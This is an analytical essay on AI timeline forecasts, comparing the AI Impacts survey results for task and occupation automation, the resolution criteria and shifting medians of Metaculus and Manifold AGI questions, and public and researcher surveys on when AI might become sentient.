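| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 131 | 169 | 104 |
| All tasks (HLMI) | – | 74 | 30 |

Much of the gap appears with a single job, AI research. HLMI covers the tasks of that job, yet North American respondents dated its automation 50 years later than HLMI, and Asian respondents 79 years later. The Asian group expected machines to be able to do all occupations five years before they could do AI research, which is impossible. The five-year difference is small enough to come from curve fitting, but it shows that these dates only roughly reflect respondents' beliefs.

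#### Physical work

The respondents did not generally expect physical jobs to be automated last. They thought machines could drive trucks within about a decade and perform surgery long before they could do AI research. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the gap, which is that people might associate jobs with bodies and tools, and tasks with software, and so expect FAOL to come only after capable robots.

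The 2023 respondents also named a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the physical, life and social sciences with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49. Some of the healthcare jobs require skilled hands. Robotics may have led some people to give later dates, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

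#### Adoption

"Full automation of labor" sounds like a description of what workplaces have already adopted rather than what is possible. After interviewing people to test the questions, Grace and colleagues suspected that some read the phrase this way despite being instructed otherwise. Their answers could then be decades later because of laws, habits and the cost of replacing equipment.

Again, the forecasts for individual jobs are some evidence against this. If respondents had been predicting when trucking companies would replace their drivers, they would probably have allowed more than 10 to 13 years from 2016. Slow adoption is also a poor explanation for the very late date for AI researchers, because AI laboratories would have a strong incentive to use machines that did research better and more cheaply than their staff. It could still have affected FAOL through other jobs, such as teaching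 or medicine, where adoption might be slower.

#### A disruption to science

Only the HLMI respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Those who answered about FAOL could allow for a war, a pandemic or a ban on AI research, which would be a good reason to give later dates.

Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event and that any major disruption to science would delay it past 2047. The researchers give the event a 50% chance by 2047 without a disruption but 16% overall, so they would have to put the chance of avoiding one at about 16 ÷ 50 = 32%. That implies about a 68% chance of a serious disruption to science within 24 years. A few of them may believe this, but it is implausible as the average view, so the missing assumption probably accounts for a small part of the gap.

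#### The questions that came first

After dating the four jobs, the FAOL respondents chose a job they expected to be among the last to become automatable and dated that too, before giving a date for all jobs. Someone who had just said a mathematician's job would become automatable in 2120 could hardly then give 2050 for all jobs. The HLMI respondents had no such reminder that a joint threshold is reached only when its last condition is met.

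If this explains the gap, the later date may be the more carefully considered one. But respondents gave very late dates for automating the AI researcher's job before they had to think of a final job. Earlier questions about truck drivers and shop staff could still have encouraged them to spread out their answers, because they had just given early dates for jobs they saw as easier. However, the AI researchers Walsh surveyed also considered a long list of occupations first, and their median of 2061 was the same as the 2016 forecast for HLMI. Thinking about many jobs therefore doesn't always lead people to dates in the next century, although Walsh's event was easier to reach.

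#### The word "occupation"

The remaining possibility is that people imagine different things when they read "task" and "occupation". In machine learning, a task is often a short, well-defined problem with a score, such as translating a sentence. An occupation suggests years of varied work in which someone has to decide what to do next and take responsibility for mistakes. Respondents may have made this distinction even though the definitions don't support it, since deciding what to do next is also a task. That would fit the late dates for automating the job of AI researcher, because respondents know from experience how much of that job doesn't resemble a benchmark. Support theory allows for such an effect, since it holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves.

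The survey results cannot show how much each explanation contributes, because the wording, the preceding questions and the assumption about disruption all changed together. Random assignment shows only that these changes combined made a difference. To separate their effects, organisers would need to change one thing at a time, for example by adding the assumption about disruption to the FAOL question for half of its respondents. They could also give some people both questions and ask them to explain any difference between their answers. The anonymised answers are public, so researchers can already check whether people who named a physical job as the last to be automated also gave later dates for FAOL.

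### Neither date fits the forecasts for individual tasks

The 2023 respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. Each person considered four tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Respondents expected 33 of the 39 tasks to have at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The table compares the other six with HLMI and FAOL.

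| Milestone | Years from 2023 to a 50% chance | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 | 2035 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems that leading mathematics journals would publish | 22 | 2045 |
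| **HLMI** | **24** | **2047** |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 | 2050 |
| **FAOL** | **93** | **2116** |

The HLMI date looks too early beside these forecasts. HLMI should come no earlier than the last of its tasks to become feasible, but its forecast date is three years before the date for solving a famous mathematical problem. Most people can't solve such problems either, so a machine might outperform human workers at every task without solving one. Even then, the HLMI date is only two years after the date for publishable theorems. That leaves little time for the thousands of tasks not on the list, unless nearly all of them become feasible together.

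The FAOL date looks too late. It is 66 years after the date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, so machines would have to remain unable to do some job for about two more generations. Yet the kinds of jobs respondents most often named as the last to be automated were in computing, mathematics and science, where they expected AI to be writing good papers and proving new theorems by the 2040s. The gap might be believable if they had mostly been thinking of nurses or plumbers.

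The organisers also tried to estimate a date indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area of AI had happened since they began working in it. Projecting the same rate forward gave a median of 19 years. This is much closer to the HLMI forecast than to the FAOL forecast, but it applies to a typical area, and reaching human level in every area would take longer. On the other hand, the projection assumes a constant rate, while 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

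The broad forecasts also changed much more than the specific ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved an average of one year earlier, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Most of these tasks were only a few years away, so their dates had less room to move. But since 2016, the two kinds of forecast have moved in opposite directions. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates, while HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. A change in the HLMI date is therefore a poor guide to what researchers think about any particular ability.

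### Researchers did not expect HLMI to cause an immediate explosion

HLMI includes the ability to do AI research, so anyone who agrees with Good or Vinge might expect runaway progress to begin almost as soon as HLMI arrives. AI Impacts asked about this separately. Between 281 and 299 people answered each question in 2023, and the table gives their median probabilities.

| Event | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
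|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress becomes dramatically faster | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

Other respondents considered a version of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in which feedback from AI systems that do nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument "about an even chance" of being broadly correct. This is consistent with the 20% in the table, because the argument is only that the feedback *could* have this effect, and the period is up to five years.

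Only one of these medians changed between 2016 and 2023. The chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI rose from 50% to 60%. Over the same period, the HLMI date moved 14 years earlier. Researchers could come to expect machines to match people much sooner without much changing their estimates of how quickly machines would then surpass people.

We can also estimate a rough date for superintelligence from the answers. If we treat the wait for HLMI and the wait from HLMI to superintelligence as exponential and independent, the median date for AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions is about 2080, more than 30 years after HLMI. Reporting the HLMI date, 2047, as the date of "the singularity" would merge two events that most respondents expected to be decades apart.

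This calculation makes the FAOL date even harder to accept. It gives about a 48% chance that AI will be *vastly better* than people at every profession by 2077, while the exponential curve for FAOL gives only about a 33% chance that machines will be able to do every job at all by then.

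## What do the AGI questions on forecasting platforms measure?

The AI Impacts surveys described each event in a few sentences and left respondents to imagine the rest. Forecasting websites define events in more detail. On Metaculus, each question has written resolution criteria. Anyone can post a forecast and revise it later, and the site combines the forecasts into a running median. Its two main questions about general AI had roughly 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters by the second half of 2026. Both are joint thresholds, which are reached only when several conditions are all met, and readers can learn little about those conditions from the short titles.

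### The conditions for "weakly general" AI

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks for the date when such a system is first "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The criteria, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces in full, require one system to do four things:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award in a former annual contest for chatbots.
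- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, using only images of the pages.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

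The system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or name the objects it sees in the game. This stops a developer from meeting the criteria with four specialised programs joined together. None of the criteria involves AI research or sentience, and the question's author thought a typical college-educated person could easily do all the tasks.

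| Condition | When an AI system first plausibly met it | What is still in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2023 | Little |
| SAT mathematics | 2023 | Whether the training data held fewer than ten SAT exams |
| Silver Turing test | 2025, in short tests | Whether a machine can fool expert judges for 25 minutes |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2018, by specialised programs | Whether a general system can do it within 100 hours |
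| All four in one system | Not yet shown | – |

The two written tests were the easiest. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, around the 89th percentile, and 87.5% on WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-type puzzles. Two months later, Google reported that PaLM 2 scored 90.9% on the same puzzles.

The limit on training data makes the SAT result less certain. A model trained on a large part of the web has very probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so GPT-4 may have had the ability without meeting the condition. Outsiders can't check, because developers seldom publish what they trained on. The question's author presumably wanted to exclude a system that had memorised the exam. That was a sensible precaution in 2020, but it is awkward to apply to models trained on text collected in bulk.

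### A contest that no longer exists

*On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with an opponent. In the final of the traditional contest, four judges each questioned one program and one person in each of four 25-minute rounds. A judge who found a weak point could spend the rest of the round on it. To win silver, a program had to fool half the judges.

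The essay also points out that even a perfect imitator would sometimes lose by chance. If each of four judges can only guess, the program fools at least two of them 11 times out of 16, or 69% of the time. It would lose almost a third of contests, so "reliably" can't mean winning every time. A program that each judge chose 59% of the time, the rate for GPT-5 in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, would win silver in 81% of contests. At 30% per judge, it would win in 35%. Whether a program meets the condition therefore depends heavily on how much expert judges gain from the extra ten minutes, which the experiments since 2025 haven't measured.

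Turing foresaw that a machine could also fail by answering questions too well. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze prize in 2018, said that a person asked for the population of Norway would probably say "no idea".

The Loebner Prize contest last ran in 2019, so nobody can meet the condition by winning it. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". A related Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, stood at 60% in late 2024, when it had closed to new forecasts and was awaiting a decision. The weak AGI question requires only a test "of the type" that would win, so someone could organise a substitute, but no AI company has an obvious reason to.

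### Why a 1984 video game still matters

Montezuma's Revenge is hard for learning programs because the player has to do many things in the right order before scoring any points, so a program that learns from its score gets almost no guidance. In October 2018, *Reinforcement Learning with Prediction-Based Rewards* (Willison, 2018) described an OpenAI program that got around this by seeking out situations it could not predict. It occasionally found all 24 rooms. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) describes a much stronger program that a team at Uber announced a month later. The best earlier program had averaged 11,347 points and completed the first level in one of ten tries.

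Neither program comes close to meeting the Metaculus condition. Programs of that generation learned from a billion or more frames, which is over 4,600 hours of play at 60 frames a second, compared with the condition's 100 hours. Go-Explore also returned to promising positions by restoring saved states of the game, which a player with standard controls can't do. Neither program could hold a conversation or sit an exam.

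Blockchain News reported a February 14, 2026 post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who listed the conditions that models as early as GPT-3 had met and said only the Atari game remained. This slightly overstates the models' progress, since GPT-3 got about 78% on WinoGrande and a five-minute chat with students is easier than the Loebner final. The essay *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* goes further, saying the question seems "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and an Atari-playing program called Agent57 appeared. But those were two separate systems, one for language and one for games, and the unification rule is meant to exclude such combinations.

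General-purpose models have since become much better at games. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in about 3,300 steps for less than $600, according to Notebookcheck. The game paused while the model was reasoning and otherwise ran in real time, and the whole run took roughly 24 hours.

Whether a similar run through Montezuma's Revenge would meet the criteria depends on what "real-time play" means. If it means time on the game's own clock, pauses don't count toward the 100 hours and the limit is generous. But if it means playing without stopping the game, a run with pauses doesn't qualify, however few hours it takes. It is also unclear whether a model that has read walkthroughs of a famous game has "learned" it from visual inputs. A human player could read them too, but limiting the hours has little point if the model already knows the route.

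Metaculus has also asked about the game alone, in *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021). That question allows less than 30 minutes, a limit 200 times stricter than the one in the weakly general AI question. Its median forecast was February 2026, earlier than nearly every median the site has shown for weakly general AI. Only 61 people answered, but their forecast fits the view that the hard part is getting one system to do all the tasks, and that a specialised program could learn the game sooner.

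The weak AGI question was still open in the second half of 2026. It can resolve through a direct demonstration or a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author, listed as Anthony, and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day someone first publicly described the qualifying system and its capabilities, even if the vote comes much later. A forecaster can therefore reasonably put some probability on dates that have already passed.

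### "General" AI adds a robot

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) drops the SAT, the schemas and the video game. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, lists the conditions that replace them:

- The system reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio.
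- With suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
- On a question-and-answer test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers dozens of academic subjects, it averages at least 90% and scores at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming test called APPS, counting only its first answer.

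Again, one unified system has to do everything. For the conversation and the model car, a single successful demonstration is enough.

The question's criteria have since become easier to meet. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows that by February 2026 the question no longer required at least 75% in every subject, only a 90% average. The median forecast was then April 2033, close to the June 2033 median from four months earlier. The change may have had little effect on the median because forecasters probably expect AI to meet the robot or conversation condition last.

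Critics have called the question both too strict and too weak. Those who find it too strict object to the robotics requirement, because an AI system could do most office work, or most AI research, years before it could handle small plastic parts. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the market's creator will feel comfortable using the term AGI for the system that meets the criteria. The creator worries that a model that can't develop new capabilities for itself could still qualify. The price implied a 76% chance that the criteria are too weak, though only seven people had traded.

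Both criticisms can be right. Meeting every condition wouldn't prove general ability, because a developer could train for each of these narrow skills. But the robot requirement alone can delay the date when all the conditions are met.

### Why the date moved later while AI improved

The table shows how the two medians changed over time. The earliest figures come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written soon after GPT-4 came out. The later ones come from copies of the questions that carry a date or whose date can be worked out.

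| When recorded | Weakly general AI | Wait | General AI | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | 30 years | – | The Decoder |
| About early 2022 | October 2042 | 20 years | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | under 3 years | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Early 2025 | – | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| Mid-2025 | May 2027 | 2 years | – | Metaculus |
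| Later in summer 2025 | April 2027 | under 2 years | – | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 years | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | – | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 | 2 years | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | about 1 year | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Between early 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved almost 17 years earlier. By mid-2026, the forecast date was nearly two and a half years later than it had been in 2023, although AI systems had become far more capable.

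Much of the later movement in the median date comes from the passing of time. Each year that an event doesn't happen, that year drops out of the forecast. If forecasters always think the event is two years away, its median date gets a year later every year. The expected wait for weakly general AI did shrink after 2023, but by less than a year per year, so the median date still moved later.

The conditions explain why it didn't shrink faster. After 2023, better scores on exams and language puzzles could no longer bring the date forward, because AI had already met those conditions or come very close. The date now depended on whether anyone would build a system that learned an old video game and then have expert judges test it. AI companies had little reason to do either. To pass as human, a chatbot would have to hide knowledge that most people lack, such as the population of Norway, and training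 it to do that doesn't help a company that wants it to write software.

This doesn't explain why the date for general AI moved three years later in well under a year during 2025. The time left until that date grew from about five years to more than seven and a half. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic, or different people may have been forecasting. The question had gained about 300 forecasters in that time, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. Some users apply a rule of thumb that the number of new forecasts needed to move a median substantially is about the square root of the number of forecasters, which is only 42 for 1,800 people. The site also invites users to vote on factors that would change the date, but these are little help, since one of the most popular for weakly general AI in October 2025 was an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna.

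### Does superintelligence come before general AI?

A third question on the site asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and superintelligence. It defines superintelligence very broadly, as AI that can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, either directly or by designing other machines to do it. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus showed these forecasts:

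| Question | Forecasters | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | about 1,800 | September 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 2029 |
| Wait from weakly general AI to superintelligence | 357 | 8.45 months | 28.1 months | 117 months |
| General AI | about 1,900 | March 2028 | November 8, 2030 | October 2036 |

Adding 28.1 months to September 3, 2027 puts superintelligence in early January 2030, ten months before general AI. That order makes no sense, because a machine that matches the best humans at everything can also assemble a model car. The same inconsistency appeared in late October 2025, when the calculation gave July 2030 for superintelligence, almost three years before the June 2033 median for general AI.

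Robotics is the obvious explanation. Forecasters might picture superintelligence as a mind without a body and expect it well before a dexterous robot. The definition rules this out because it includes physical tasks, but forecasters who didn't read it could have answered that way.

The three medians also come from different groups. The question about the wait drew only a fifth as many forecasters as the one about weakly general AI. People who choose to answer a question about superintelligence may well be those who expect it soon.

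But the sum is also wrong, because medians don't generally add. Suppose two independent waits follow one another, each exponentially distributed with a median of ten years. The median of the total is about 24 years, not 20, because each wait could be very long but can't be shorter than zero, and the long possibilities pull the median of the total upwards.

The effect is large here because the forecast wait for superintelligence is very uncertain, with a one-in-four chance of more than 117 months. Fitting skewed curves to the quartiles in the table and treating the two waits as independent gives a median date for superintelligence of about early 2032. That is more than a year after the date for general AI, so the contradiction disappears. If the two waits were perfectly correlated, their medians would add and the date would be January 2030 again. A forecaster who expects slow progress on one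 would probably expect slow progress on the other, so the median lies between these two dates.

The 2026 figures are therefore compatible with a sensible order. The October 2025 figures are harder to reconcile with one, because a similar correction of about two years would still leave superintelligence almost a year too early. Robotics or the mix of forecasters has to explain the remaining gap.

Measuring the wait for superintelligence from the date of "weakly general" AI can also mislead. If that question stays open mainly because nobody has bothered with the video game, AI could become extremely capable in the meantime. Superintelligence might then follow within weeks of the official date, which would look like an intelligence explosion only because the wait was measured from so late a date.

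### A Turing test in place of AGI

Some forecasters use a single demanding test instead of a long list of conditions. On Manifold, people trade shares in possible outcomes with play money, and the prices act as probabilities. Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year when an AI system can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. It cites the Kurzweil–Kapor bet and a similar Metaculus question as examples of suitable rules. The test is a proxy threshold for AGI, since it measures whether an AI can be distinguished from a human in conversation under expert questioning. Manifold uses the market for the large clock on its AI page, so visitors see the forecast date for passing this test presented as the date for AGI.

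Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, also used an adversarial Turing test to define AGI in its forecasts published in early 2023. Its members' combined answers gave about a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and an even chance by the early 2040s.

The main objection is that a machine could pass the test too late or too early to show when AI starts to have large effects. Experts might still be able to tell a machine from a person long after machines had transformed the economy, or even become able to take power from people. A machine could also pass but have little effect on the economy, because regulators restrict it or it costs more than human workers. Critics who care about economic growth or catastrophe would rather have forecasts of those than of the test.

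Some Manifold traders also raised a practical problem. One argued that no company will ever train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose his bet on a strict reading even if machines become cleverer than people. The short experiments are some evidence against this, since instructions to adopt a persona were enough for GPT-4.5 to pass. But keeping up a false life story for two hours, against judges who know what to look for, may take more than a prompt.

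The same trader defended the test by noting that Turing knew it was biased against the machine. The bias is deliberate, because a machine that passes despite it leaves less room for doubt. Metaculus similarly says that a high-quality test would be extremely hard for a machine to pass without wide knowledge, common sense and reasoning at least as good as a person's. A forum user discussing Jones and Bergen's experiments accepted that machines had passed the test Turing described but still considered the stricter version useful.

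This is a good argument for taking a passing result seriously, but a much weaker one for using the test to date AGI's arrival. It gives no reason to think that a machine with general ability would pass promptly, or that anyone would hold the test. The market's wording avoids the second problem by requiring only that a machine be *capable* of passing, but someone then has to judge that without a test result.

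Metaculus forecasters seem to expect AGI to arrive close to when an AI passes the Turing test. Their median for *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was once May 2029. On a companion question, forecasters expected AGI only 1.33 years after the easier silver test, though just 41 people had answered.

The two platforms can also agree by coincidence. One Manifold trader observed that the gap between the sites had closed and both forecasts were now 2030, "with different definitions though". Another noticed that Manifold's headline year was 2031 even though its prices implied a 62% chance of a date before 2030. The headline year is the probability-weighted average of the possible years, so a small chance of a very late date pulls it past the median. The last available year also stood for every later one. Comparing the headline year with Metaculus' median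 therefore means comparing different statistics about different events.

### Do forecasters answer the title or the criteria?

Metaculus awards points according to the criteria, so forecasters have a reason to read them. But the AGI questions are scheduled to stay open until about 2200, and someone who wants to express a view about AI in general can do so without thinking about Atari games. Readers can also overlook the criteria. In one online discussion, a person had used an early version of the weak question as a forecast of AI that transforms the economy, and admitted to not having read the criteria carefully. That version had called the system "an artificial general intelligence", without the "weakly", and another participant partly blamed the platform for letting the title and the conditions diverge.

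In May 2023 the forecasts gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all the weak conditions by July 2024. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* described this as hard to imagine, because two minutes of questions were usually enough to expose a chatbot. No system met the conditions by July 2024. One outcome can't refute a 25% forecast, but chatbots would have had to improve astonishingly fast to fool expert judges within 14 months.

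A reader replied that the author should instead imagine AI taking over all software research and development by then, since this would soon produce a machine that could pass the test. The author answered that fully automating research would be even harder than passing, because an imitation human doesn't need to be a genius researcher. A forecast for a conversation test can therefore depend on the forecaster's view of AI self-improvement.

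The launch of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 tested the other route to resolution, a statement by the developers. Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". His remarks do not meet the question's criteria, because he did not say that Astra could pass a Loebner-type test or explore 24 rooms of a video game, but they sound like an announcement to someone who answers the question in the title.

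Readers can feel cheated whether a platform follows a question's resolution criteria or the spirit of its title. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) contains the complaint that prediction markets and Metaculus are always "gaming resolution criteria". But if Metaculus had followed the spirit of the title for its weak AGI question, it would have had to choose between people who thought weak AGI arrived in 2020 and people who were still waiting for it in 2026.

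The choice matters for other questions that take AGI as their starting point. On the same page as the 2026 forecasts, Metaculus asks about the world five years after AGI. The median forecast for the share of the US population in work was 39.7%, compared with about 60% in recent years, although only 28 people had answered. Machines that can do most jobs could plausibly cause such a drop, but a chatbot finishing Montezuma's Revenge would be little reason to expect one.

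The history of the medians suggests that forecasters respond partly to the question's title and partly to its detailed criteria. When the date for weakly general AI fell by almost 17 years around the release of GPT-4, language models had made great progress on the exam and the puzzles but hardly any on the game. A drop that large looks like a reaction to AI in general. The date later slipped further into the future, which is hard to explain in the same way. If people had answered only the title, the steady improvement of AI after 2023 should have pulled the date earlier, and some forecasters would have said that the milestone had already been reached.

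## Do people expect sentient AI at the same time as general AI?

No condition in the Metaculus questions requires a machine to feel anything, so forecasts of sentience have to come from surveys. The Sentience Institute has run its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. For 2023, it reported that the US public's median forecast was two years for AGI and five years each for human-level AI, superintelligence, and sentient AI. These answers look like a case of bundling.

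### The matching dates came from different people

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports on two rounds of the AIMS survey that took place in 2023 with separate samples. In April and May, 1,169 people guessed how many years it would take until "robots/AIs will be sentient". Between May and July, 1,099 other people guessed when someone would create the first AGI, the first human-level AI and the first artificial superintelligence. The median guesses for sentience and superintelligence matched, but they came from different people, so the match can't show that anyone thought of the two as one event.

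Of the four milestones that AIMS asked people to date, it defined only sentience, as the capacity for positive and negative experiences. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) say in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* that they left AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence undefined on purpose, to avoid "researcher-imposed definitions".

The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* justifies leaving its terms undefined by saying that experts don't agree on definitions either, and that the public's own understanding gives later research a baseline. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn how people use the words, but defining the terms was also practical. An earlier survey of the US public, GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, defined its event as machines doing almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and asked how likely it was within 10,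 20 and 50 years.

### Round numbers can produce a match

People who guess a number of years usually choose a round one, so the medians of different groups can easily match. If 49% of a group answer two years and the rest answer five, the median is five. The median is also five if 49% answer ten years and the rest answer five, even though this group's answers are much later overall. If four medians were each picked at random from 2, 5 and 10 years, at least three would match a third of the time.

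The sentience forecasts also show that a change in such a median can mean little. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) report in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* that the median fell from ten years in 2021 to five in 2023, but the difference was not statistically significant even with more than 1,100 people in each round. Part of the fall may come from how people entered their answers. In 2021 they typed 0 for "never" and −1 for "already", and the 2023 survey swapped the two codes. Someone who typed 0 to mean "now" without reading the instructions would have counted as "never" in 2021 but as zero years in 2023.

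Other answers suggest that the public distinguishes between some milestones. The people who expected human-level AI in five years expected AGI in two, so they didn't treat the two as the same milestone. They also rated how much existing language models had each of 14 mental capacities, and their ratings fell into three clusters. "Having feelings" and "experiencing emotions" formed their own cluster, separate from "thinking analytically" and "being rational", so people who think a chatbot reasons well don't necessarily think it feels anything.

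The identical medians for human-level AI and superintelligence are a more plausible sign of bundling, because they came from one sample. But the medians could match even if most people gave different answers for the two milestones. The survey's data are public, so researchers could count how many people gave the same answer for both.

### What "already" and "never" add

About 20% of respondents in 2023 thought that some AI was already sentient, and 10% thought AI would never be sentient. The median of five years counts the first group as zero and leaves out the second. Out of 100 people, that leaves 20 zeros and 70 future dates, so the median is about the 25th earliest of the future dates. Nearly two thirds of the people who expected sentience in the future therefore gave five years or longer. Counting "never" as later than any date would move the median to the 30th future date, which could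 still be five years if enough people gave that answer.

The 20% of respondents who believed some AI was already sentient are also evidence against a single date for sentient AI and AGI. Unless they thought AGI had arrived too, they believed a machine could be sentient before it had general ability. Only 10% of respondents thought ChatGPT was sentient, so many of the 20% probably had another machine in mind.

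A later round gives no sign that this belief was spreading. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in November and December 2024, 17% of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people said that sentient AI existed, 45% said it didn't and 38% weren't sure. Asked whether sentient AI was possible, 25% said no and 40% weren't sure. That is much more doubt than in 2023, when 10% typed the code for "never". People who aren't sure the event can happen may still give a date when a question asks for a number of years.

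The Sentience Institute ran another round and a supplement in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no forecasts from them.

### The two-year forecasts have run out, but nobody can grade them

The median date for AGI passed in mid-2025. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, the forecast failed, because GPT-5 scored only 57% that year. But if a respondent took AGI to mean a chatbot that can discuss almost any subject, it already existed when the survey began. The median respondent seems to have meant something weaker than human-level AI, since the median date for that was three years later, but many kinds of machine fit that description. Choosing a definition now wouldn't solve the problem, because respondents might have given different dates if they had seen that definition.

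Even the order in which people expect the milestones depends on how the questions are worded. The Sentience Institute points out that human-level AI looked easier than AGI in Metaculus forecasts, unlike in the public's answers. Metaculus forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but a machine could meet that question's criteria by passing a Turing-like test with three judges.

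The answers would be hard to score even with a definition. Each person gave one guess without a probability, which a Brier score requires. Someone who was almost certain of two years would give the same answer as someone who picked two from a range of fifty years.

### AI researchers gave 2050 for subjective experience

Surveys devoted to sentience have asked for probabilities, and the forecast dates are much later. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. The survey defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive or feel things from one's own point of view. This is broader than sentience, because it covers machines that AIMS would exclude, such as one that had visual experiences but no pleasure or pain.

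As in the AI Impacts surveys, some respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates and others gave dates for fixed probabilities. The table shows the medians.

| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that it will never exist | 10% | 25% |
| Date for a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
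| Date for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Date for a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

The last row can't be right for many respondents. Someone who gives a 25% chance that no AI will ever have subjective experience can give at most a 75% chance that one will by any date. At least half of the public gave "never" a probability of 25% or more, yet the median date for a 90% chance was 2075. Dreksler and colleagues explain that people asked for a year could not answer "never", which may have made their dates too early. This problem affects the 50% date less, though that date is also a round number.

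The US public's date of 2050 is 22 years later than the five-year AIMS median implies. AIMS respondents gave a guess instead of a probability, and the median leaves out those who said "never". Dreksler and colleagues also recruited the public through Prolific. When Pauketat and colleagues compared Prolific users with their representative sample in 2024, 11% of the Prolific users thought sentient AI already existed, compared with 17% of the representative sample. The difference in samples could explain some of the gap, but surely not two decades of it.

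Researchers' forecasts for subjective experience can be compared fairly well with forecasts for general AI, because Dreksler and colleagues sampled randomly from the list of authors that Grace and colleagues had compiled for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Researchers from that list gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task (HLMI) by 2047 and every occupation (FAOL) by 2116. The 50% date for subjective experience is therefore three years after general AI by the first definition and 66 years before it by the second. The two surveys had mostly different respondents, and only 6.2% of those invited to the later one took part. But the wording of the general AI question matters so much that these surveys can't show which milestone researchers expect first.

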